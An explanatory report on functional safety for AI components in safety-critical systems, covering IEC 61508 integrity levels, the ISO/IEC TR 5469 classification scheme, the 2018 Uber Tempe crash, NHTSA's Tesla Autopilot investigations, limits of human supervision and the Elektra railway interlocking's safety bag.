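# Safety management for autonomous AI functions in safety-critical systems

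## Safety functions and three ways to keep an AI component safe

Many cars now brake by themselves when a pedestrian steps into the road. In a typical design, a camera films the road ahead, a neural network looks for people in each image, and the car brakes if the network detects someone in its path. The network is called a learned component because it was trained on example pictures rather than programmed with rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Some of its decisions will be wrong. It may miss a child who steps out from behind a van, or mistake a shadow for a person and stop the car on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

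Something has to keep either mistake from killing someone. Safety management is the means of preventing dangerous behaviour in an AI component, or of catching it before it does harm. (Safety standards also speak of *functional safety management*, which is the organised process of planning, roles, reviews and records around a safety system. That is a separate matter and always carries its full name.)

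### Safety functions and how they fail

A safety function, such as emergency braking, is meant to "achieve or maintain a safe state" of equipment when a particular hazardous event threatens. The term comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems that use electronics and software, first published in 1998. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes this definition from the standard and gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) mentions a light barrier that shuts a machine down. Designers first try to remove the hazard itself, then use safety functions, and rely on warning signs last.

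The safe state of a factory press is standstill. A car's usually is too, but not in the fast lane of a motorway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its safe state is a course clear of the ground and other traffic. It therefore lacks the easy fallback available to machines that can simply switch off when an AI component malfunctions.

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that a safety system usually consists of sensors, a programmable controller, and devices such as valves that can intervene and restore the safe state. In the braking car, the neural network sits between the camera and the brakes and recognises the hazard.

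Failures in such a chain can be random or systematic. A random failure comes from hardware, as when a part wears out or a bit flips in memory, and duplicate parts and self-tests are good defences against it. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, manufacturing or operating procedures, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone removes the cause. Adler and Klaes note that all software faults count as systematic. Engineers worried about software faults long before AI. Safety logic ran on electromechanical relays until the 1980s, and Lundteigen recounts that many professionals at first doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems, partly because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until an unusual condition triggered it.

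A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming of the design or the trained model that causes danger even though nothing has broken. For example, a car might fail to stop for a pedestrian bent under a large umbrella because its training pictures showed nobody like that, even though the camera, processor and code all work as intended. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the research, describes the general case, in which a safety function fails because it meets operating conditions that were left out of the perception algorithm's training. An input unlike the model's training data is called an out-of-distribution input. The car industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such performance limits. One defence is to define an operational design domain, which is the set of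 roads, weather and speeds in which the system should work, and to keep the car inside it.

An engineer can look for systematic faults in ordinary software by comparing the program with its specification. A learned component has no full specification. Its training data serve as the substitute, and nobody can look through a million pictures and tell which situations are missing.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

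A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously and how rigorously its makers must develop it. IEC 61508 defines four levels. The limit on dangerous failures is expressed as a probability of failing when needed for functions that seldom have to act, and as failures per hour for functions that act often or continuously.

| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
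|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Engineers set the safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing the risk the equipment would pose without the safety function with the risk they can tolerate. Each further factor of ten between the two raises the level by about one. Lundteigen likens the SIL to the weight of snow that a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands.

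Carmakers have their own scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, based on how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives some types of unwanted braking as examples of ASIL D, the highest level. So a designer cannot make the car safe just by letting the network brake whenever its output is uncertain.

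The strictest figure in the table is one dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues print this as "114.155 years", using the point as a thousands separator. They compare it with an accuracy of 99%, which is considered excellent for AI in general. A network that processes ten images a second with 99% accuracy gets 360 of 36,000 images wrong every hour.

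Those two numbers measure different things, though. Most misread images do no harm, and a system that follows objects over time can ignore one bad image. But errors in consecutive images are not independent. Someone whom the network fails to recognise in one image looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so the network will probably miss that person again. If a system fails only when five images in a row are wrong, its probability of failure at each attempt is therefore higher than the 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, that independent errors would give.

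Adler and Klaes make a fairer comparison by using failures per demand. A SIL 4 function is allowed to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand cases, even after developers have applied many of the usual remedies. The best of these models would fail ten times too often for the lenient end of SIL 4, though on paper it would meet SIL 2.

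It would not earn SIL 2, because the standard applies its target rates only to random hardware faults. For software, the standard instead has tables of development measures that grow more demanding as the SIL rises. Adler and Klaes argue that new measures for AI should be as effective as the existing ones are for ordinary software at the same SIL, but that this is hard to establish because the standards contain no metric for the effectiveness of the existing measures. A more accurate network would come closer to the target rate but would not solve this problem.

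### A person, a conventional system, or evidence about the AI itself

An AI component that errs too often for its job can still do the job if a person or a conventional system compensates for its errors. Otherwise, the developers have to produce evidence that the component is good enough on its own. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469. In the same year, the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

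A person can watch the AI and step in, as the driver of the braking car can. TR 5469 accepts human supervision as one option but says that supervisors sometimes fail to reduce the risk enough, and can increase it. In its example, a driver who does not know the road has black ice cannot see why the car is going so carefully, and takes over. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cite overload, oversights and slow reactions as limits on human supervision.

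A conventional system is hardware or software built without AI under established safety standards. One such system is the safety bag, an independent checker that lets an output through only if it satisfies fixed safety rules. Another is run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and switches to a trusted backup before the system crosses a limit. Both have drawbacks. According to TR 5469, if the limits are too simple, the AI behaves much like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using AI. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues warn that a checker with too many false alarms can also cause new hazards elsewhere in the system.

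Offloading means giving safety management to a person or a conventional system. Without it, the case for safety has to rest on evidence about the AI component, such as a mathematical proof about its outputs, test results or a service record. Engineers present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A system in which several networks vote also relies on such evidence, unless a non-AI part catches their errors. Networks that share a weakness would agree on the wrong answer. TR 5469, which includes voting among its design patterns, suggests making the networks differ in their training data, labelling rules, sensors and development teams.

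How easy it is to offload depends on the system's environment and on how much people supervise it. The survey's main distinction is between three kinds of system. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues call a system *automatic* if it works without people in a closed environment whose safety rules the designers know in advance. Their example is railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes. A *heteronomous* system, the standards term for a supervised one, works in an open or partly open environment with some human control. An *autonomous* system works in an open environment with no human control or supervision. Engineers can write the known rules of a closed environment into a checker, and a supervised system has a person to fall back on. An autonomous system has nobody watching, and it meets so many different situations that complete rules are hard to write.

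Safety management depends on whether something outside the AI can catch an error in time, and the survey's labels do not always show this. The survey counts levels 1 to 4 of the car industry's automation scale, which runs up to level 5, as supervised. Yet a level 4 car drives without a driver's help inside its operational design domain.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues reached a similar central conclusion. AI that makes its own decisions had already passed certification in automatic systems, with a safety bag or a similar measure around it, and AI under human supervision was common in driver assistance. But for systems that "cannot offload safety management onto humans or non-AI systems", they judged that generic methods, techniques and processes still needed a significant research effort. Their tables include individual studies that used formal verification, that is, mathematical proof, on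 tasks such as overtaking by a self-driving car, but they found no method that engineers could carry from one application to the next. They also suspected that the field had achieved 80% of the results with 20% of the effort, and that the rest, very low failure rates and the evidence for them, would take far more work.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 describes such cases more finely, grading the use of AI on two scales. The first, the usage level, depends on how the AI relates to the safety function.

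| Usage level | Place of the AI | Illustration from a car with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses camera faults |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can then make automated decisions | A tool that generates part of the braking logic |
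| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test scenarios |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Speed advice that changes how often the brakes must step in |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A voice assistant on its own computer |

By this wording, the braking network is at A1 even with an attentive driver, because it can brake without the driver's approval. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues read the scale slightly differently and put driver-assistance functions that need human supervision under A2.

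The second scale is the technology class, which records whether existing safety standards can handle the technology. Engineers can develop and review a class I component under existing standards. They only partly cover a class II component, but additional requirements and methods can reduce the risk enough. No such methods are known for class III. One product can contain components of several classes. The program libraries that run a neural network can be class I, according to TR 5469, while the deep-learning model on top of them is more likely class II or III. A simple model whose parameters an engineer has set by hand can also be class I.

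The requirements for a component depend on both its class and its level. Class I components can follow the existing standards at every level. A class II component at any level from A1 to C needs what the report calls an "appropriate set of requirements", which its developers have to work out for the application. The report has no solution for class III at those levels because, when it was published, ISO and IEC knew of no set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough. All three classes are allowed at level D, the only level at which the AI may keep learning while in use.

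A class III component can move to class II if its designers add enough protection. According to Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, a safety bag or verification by a human expert can achieve this. If designers use a safety bag, it becomes the safety function, and the AI behind it no longer has to comply with the safety standard.

A conventional radar check could allow the network that brakes for shadows to brake hard only when the radar also registers an obstacle. This would prevent many of the false alarms, and if it prevented enough of them, the network could move into class II for unwanted braking. The check would not help when the network misses the child behind the van, because it can only block braking, not start it. To cover that case too, the conventional part would have to detect the child without AI and be able to brake by itself.

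Class II therefore covers two different situations. In TR 5469, the additional methods include verification and validation, which could mean tests or proofs about the model itself. The survey's examples instead rely on a checker or a person. Readers can't tell from the label "A1, class II" alone whether the developers have shown that their AI is safe or have added a safeguard against its failures.

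### A hydrogen-leak predictor, classified twice

Ships that run on compressed hydrogen fill up through a pipe from the shore. If the connection leaks into a closed space on board, the gas can catch fire once it makes up about 4% of the air. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when sensors detect that concentration. Because shutdowns are costly and disruptive, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a predictor that would warn operators earlier. During the first ten seconds of a leak, seven small neural networks estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts how the cloud will spread, with a margin of uncertainty for each forecast. The predictor only advises the operators, who can respond by slowing the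 transfer or turning on ventilation.

Flehmig and colleagues put the forecasting AI at usage level D. The shutdown has dedicated sensors and conventional logic, and it meets its required integrity without the AI, which works on copies of the sensor readings. Even if the forecast is wrong, the shutdown still trips at 4%. At level D, the ordinary standards apply regardless of technology class.

The predictor could arguably be level C instead. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which is how often the system has to act. The predictor is meant to lower that rate by letting operators deal with a leak before the shutdown system has to step in. A falsely reassuring forecast could raise it. Flehmig and colleagues mention updating the model during operation as a benefit of level D. Level C would not allow this, and the technology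 class would matter again.

If the same model closes the valves itself and the conventional trigger is removed, the networks and their errors stay the same, but the AI is now inside the safety function and makes its decision, which is level A1. Class I is not possible because existing standards do not fully cover models of this kind. Class II would need additional methods strong enough for the risk, and the test results are not encouraging. With both stages working together, the forecasts missed the measured concentration by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The limit is 4%, so a forecast of 2% is compatible with air that can already burn. The second model's 95% margins were, if anything, conservative, since they contained 99% of the readings, but they were nearly 13 percentage points wide on average. A trigger that fired whenever the upper edge reached 4% would probably fire for most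 leaks, including small ones. The data came from 32 experiments and simulations of a simple open-ended channel, while the ship's compartment will have a different shape and probably fans.

Such forecasts may well be useful as advice on a screen. But the automatic version would need the low failure rates required of safety systems, which Flehmig and colleagues themselves say "remain unachievable for data-driven models". On that evidence, the component is class III at level A1, for which TR 5469 provides no method.

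The designer could restore the conventional trigger as a backup to the model. The model could still shut the transfer down early, and if it missed a leak, the old trigger would shut the transfer down at 4%. This offloading brings the component back to class II, and might even bring it down to level C, which includes AI that adds protection and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The model could still cause unnecessary shutdowns, but here they would be more a financial loss than a danger to life.

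The other way is to collect evidence about the model. Flehmig and colleagues consider the "proven-in-use" argument that safety standards allow for ordinary software. It requires a record of the conditions of use, a history showing that dangerous failures stayed below the required rate, and an analysis of how the new use differs from the old. They regard it as an open question whether this argument can carry over directly to AI.

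### Whether the scheme ignores the actual risk

While TR 5469 was still a draft, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German accident insurers' research institute objected that its usage levels ignore the actual risk posed by the whole system and its application. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, appeared in KANBrief, the journal of Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation. A model that closes hydrogen valves next to a ship's crew and one that stops a slow conveyor belt when a parcel jams near someone's hand are both at usage level A1.

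They also considered the technology classes circular. A technology's class depends only on whether safety standards can cover it, and the report was written because those standards did not cover AI. Steimers and Bömer thought the draft's chapter on the properties of AI systems, such as the complexity of deep learning, would be a better basis for grading.

The published version partly addresses these criticisms. TR 5469 presents the scheme as an example and, in a note, describes the degree of automation, the explainability of decisions and the complexity of the environment as highly relevant to the classification. A defender could also fairly answer the conveyor belt example by saying that risk already has its own scale, the SIL, and that nobody should use the usage level without it.

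But the grid does not connect the two scales. It has one entry for class II at level A1, whether the function must reach SIL 1 or SIL 4. A footnote refers developers to the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards, which do depend on the SIL, and to the literature that the report reviews. For software, those concepts rely on the tables of development measures that Adler and Klaes found insufficient for AI. A developer who has placed a network at A1 and class II still has to decide how much more evidence SIL 4 requires than SIL 1. A successor specification now in preparation, ISO/IEC TS 22440, may settle this question.

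## Human supervision: the 2018 Tempe crash and later evidence from driver assistance

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The crash is a hard test of relying on a person to manage safety, because Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard.

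### What the software detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road, along a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
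|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
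| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software used an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object to predict where it would go. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A new object had no measurable speed, so the software usually predicted that it would stay where it was. If the classification then held for another reading, the software assigned a goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along that lane. For more than four seconds, the software therefore predicted that the woman would either stay still or move along the lane next to the car's, while she was walking steadily towards the car's path.

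The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian. It also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured movement, which required a stable classification. Uber's operators told investigators that they regularly saw people crossing there outside a crosswalk.

The system reported no sensor or software failures during the trip, so the problem was a functional insufficiency. Part of the problem was recognition, which is hard for any such system. The rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions was an ordinary design decision, and Uber changed it after the crash.

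### Why the car did not brake

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and started a one-second delay that Uber called action suppression. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

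After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had also capped braking at 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity, and limited how quickly braking could increase. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the woman when the delay began, and it would have needed about 68 feet to stop at 0.92 g. Full braking at that moment might have stopped the car just short of her, ignoring the fraction of a second that brakes take to respond. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

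The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set both to switch off whenever its software was driving. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favoured the system. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Volvo's system may not count as strictly conventional, because it recognises pedestrians with a camera and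 radar, but it was independent of Uber's software, which would have been enough here. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, the two companies had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and agreed which braking command took priority.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. Video from a camera facing her showed that she was looking down there for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so before the crash. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after.

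The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention had contributed. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience in that field.

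Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Inward-facing cameras filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber knew that operators used their phones, having caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

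The board recommended that Uber finish building a "safety management system", meaning policies, risk assessment, checks and training across the company. This is closer to what safety standards call functional safety management. In Tempe, the lack of such a system weakened safety management in the narrower sense, because nobody checked whether the human safeguard was working.

Much of this was particular to one company and one employee, but research on drivers and on people who monitor machines suggests that better staff and stricter managers would not fully solve the problem.

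### How long drivers need to take back control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from a warning, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The experiments supplied 520 average takeover times for different conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation describes how much these averages vary across conditions, and individual drivers within an experiment also vary.

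Zhang and colleagues investigated what causes the differences in takeover time by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looking for correlations across all 520 averages, and combining both approaches in one statistical model. In the paired comparisons, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so part of the takeover time reflects choice rather than ability. Across all the experiments, takeovers took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency.

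Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot show what time budget would be safe, so 2.72 seconds should not be treated as a safe allowance. Crashes come from the slowest responses, and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. A fast response can also be dangerous if, for example, the driver swerves violently.

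The experiments' figures also look better than they should for a case like Tempe, where the operator had to notice the danger by herself. Of the 520 averages, 486 came from conditions in which the car warned the driver to take over, so the figures mostly measure how fast people respond to an alarm.

### Attention when automation seldom fails

People are bad at noticing failures in automation when they have little else to do. Automation complacency is a person's inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. The NTSB reviewed the research and found evidence of it in simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The effect is smaller in simple tasks, and people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

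Developers who rely on a supervisor therefore cannot estimate the risk by multiplying the software's error rate by a miss rate measured when the software was worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that software makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses one error in 100. One error then gets through every 100,000 hours. If the developers make the software ten times better, but the supervisor now has so little to catch that he misses one error in 20, one error gets through every 200,000 hours, which only halves the risk. The research the board cites does not show how much more often drivers miss errors as the software improves.

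Training and discipline can reduce complacency, but Uber had done little to address it. However, the board had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of private cars, in Florida in 2016 and in California in 2018. Those cars had partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

### The investigation of Tesla's Autopilot

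The largest body of evidence on supervision by ordinary drivers comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In August 2021, it began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles and other obstacles at accident scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use.

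The agency set aside 377 of the crashes because the data were unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully in use. In 211 crashes, the largest remaining group, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight cases. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators examined the driver's actions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Most of these drivers had more time to react than the experiments suggest people need.

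The figures cannot show how often supervision fails, because there is no crash report when a driver spots a stationary fire engine and brakes normally. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate either. Tesla mostly received automatic data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

Autopilot's design also increased the harm from inattention, which may be a general human tendency. When a driver tried to correct the steering, the system resisted and then switched its steering off, while competing systems paused and resumed. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with few restrictions on where they could use Autopilot. It also criticised the name for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

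Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, a website that covers the company, the update added checks on the use of automatic steering away from motorways and near traffic controls, and suspended the feature for drivers who were repeatedly inattentive.

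NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall, after finding a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. On the same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, one concern was that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts installations and does not show whether drivers now pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result of its new inquiry.

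NHTSA has also been investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which still needs a driver's supervision. In March 2026, it moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes as a typical step before a potential recall. The preliminary stage had covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect that poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately.

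In June, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The regulator opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 involving Teslas with such systems (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). In September, a member of Congress urged the agency to act on misuse of Tesla's driver-assistance systems (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). Two months later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in partly redacted federal records. Such reports record that a system was in use, but do not establish that it caused the crash or that the driver was inattentive.

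### Four conditions for effective supervision

A person can manage the safety of an AI component only if they have enough time to act, have information about the danger, have practiced taking over, and are paying attention at the right moment. The operator in the Tempe crash met some of these conditions.

An attentive operator probably had enough time to stop the car, with little to spare. The NTSB estimated that the operator could have done so by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site, or within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. These figures seem cautious because they appear to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed for braking from the time left before the impact, although a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. The car left the bend about 243 feet from the crash site and needed about 73 feet to stop, which leaves roughly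 2.6 seconds to respond. Participants in urgent experiments took 2.25 seconds on average, so an attentive operator had a reasonable chance of stopping and a better one of slowing down. Uber also told its operators to keep their hands close to the wheel and a foot over the brake, while the participants had their hands and feet away from the controls.

**Information.** Nothing blocked the operator's view of the pedestrian during the last 5.6 seconds. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian without alerting the operator, so she had no sign that it was having trouble. Tesla drivers have faced a related problem. In 111 of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. Investigators analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds. Those drivers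 may not have realised that nobody was steering.

**Practice.** Lack of practice does not explain the crash. Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, including exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The operator had also taken over about 19 minutes before the crash, three seconds after the software warned her that it was about to disengage. Lack of practice could matter more for private drivers, who get no such training and rarely need to take over from a good system.

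Supervision broke down through inattention, since the operator was looking at the console for nearly all of the time in which she could have acted.

She had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier warning. If an alarm had sounded at the first detection and she had responded as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, enough to stop. But the software predicted no conflict at that point, so it would not have triggered an alarm. It registered the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a three-second response. An alarm that depends on the AI's own judgement helps only with errors that the AI can detect early. The supervisor has to notice any other danger unaided, which people do badly.

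### Driver monitoring and slower processes

Supervision still has value. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. Operators presumably prevented other crashes, although the report does not include a count of their successful interventions.

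Monitoring the operator is the most direct remedy for inattention. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a system would have been triggered repeatedly on the night of the crash. In the last three minutes, seven of the operator's glances lasted at least three seconds, and on the previous lap she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. A few chimes and a call from a supervisor would probably have made her stop watching television long before the pedestrian stepped into the road.

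However, a driver can pass a monitor's checks without paying attention. The drivers in the Tesla crashes had met the company's pre-recall criteria for engagement but still reacted late or not at all. Eye-tracking cameras check attention more closely, but a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. Uber could also discipline its employees, whereas a private owner has no supervisor and may be able to turn off part of the monitoring. Even perfect monitoring would not give a driver more time to react to an emergency that develops in one second.

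Supervision is more likely to work when people have more time. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, drivers were given a 60-second countdown to the point when they would have to take over. They took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, which left most of them ample time to look around and settle into position. The operators of a slow industrial process may have several minutes. They can check a second instrument, ask a colleague or shut the process down in an orderly way, so it no longer matters whether they react in two seconds or four.

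Extra time helps little, however, if operators are not monitoring the system. The *Royal Majesty*, the passenger ship in the board's review of complacency, ran aground near Nantucket in 1995, even though a ship's crew normally has far longer than a driver to notice a mistake. A slow process therefore still needs a way to get its operators' attention. If the AI does not detect its own error, the alarm has to come from another source, such as an independent sensor with a fixed limit.

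## Conventional checkers: a railway interlocking and an aircraft steered by camera

A conventional checker compares each output of an AI component with fixed rules or limits, and can block or replace any that break them without waiting for a person. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues list several such systems. The only one they put at SIL 4 is Elektra, an Austrian railway interlocking.

### Elektra's two channels

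An interlocking controls a station's signals and its points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. When a signaller requests a route, the interlocking moves the points into position, locks them and turns the signal green, provided no other train can enter the route. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that Alcatel Austria began developing the Elektra interlocking in 1985 and put the first one into service in 1989, and that about 15 were running when it was written. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) describes a later one with 188 points at the Wels marshalling yard, which Alcatel called the largest electronic interlocking operating in Austria.

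Elektra has two channels with different designs, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other. One channel works out the commands for the signals and points. The other, the safety bag, only checks each proposed command against a set of safety rules and the current state of the tracks, and blocks any that the rules don't allow.

Suppose the first channel proposes to turn a signal green. A rule might require that all points on the route are locked and that the track ahead is empty. If one set of points is still unlocked, the safety bag blocks the command, the signal stays red and the train waits. The safety bag can always block the command safely because a red signal is a safe state.

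Elektra also runs three copies of its hardware in parallel. The copies protect it against random failures, and the two designs against systematic ones.

### Which channel used AI

The survey lists the Elektra interlocking as class II, with the safety bag as the technique for making its AI safe. A reader would conclude that AI works out Elektra's commands and a conventional program checks them.

Elektra's developers did the opposite and used AI to check ordinary software. Klein's 1991 paper, one of the two sources that the survey cites for Elektra, calls the safety bag an expert system in its title. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules written by specialists, and it was a leading form of AI in the 1980s. In an earlier paper, *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) proposed AI as a way to make such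 systems safer. They were then building a complete prototype of Elektra's safety module in OPS83, an AI programming language, with about 100 to 200 safety rules.

The survey also classifies Elektra as "optimization", its label for algorithms that search for a good solution by repeated improvement. But by the survey's definitions, a program made of written rules belongs under "symbolists", the label for AI based on logic.

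Elektra is therefore evidence that AI made of written rules can carry out a safety function at the highest level. It is not a precedent for putting a checker around an untrusted AI component, because the AI was the part that the railway trusted. Class II also looks wrong, since the safety bag cannot be the added measure that compensates for its own weaknesses. Class I seems more plausible, because engineers can read each rule and compare it with the railway's operating rules, although they also have to check how the rules interact. The survey itself cites Klein's paper as an example of AI that engineers can develop through the traditional sequence of specification, design, implementation and testing.

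The survey's statement that AI has passed certification in automatic systems is still true, but it has little bearing on learned components, which have no rules for an engineer to read.

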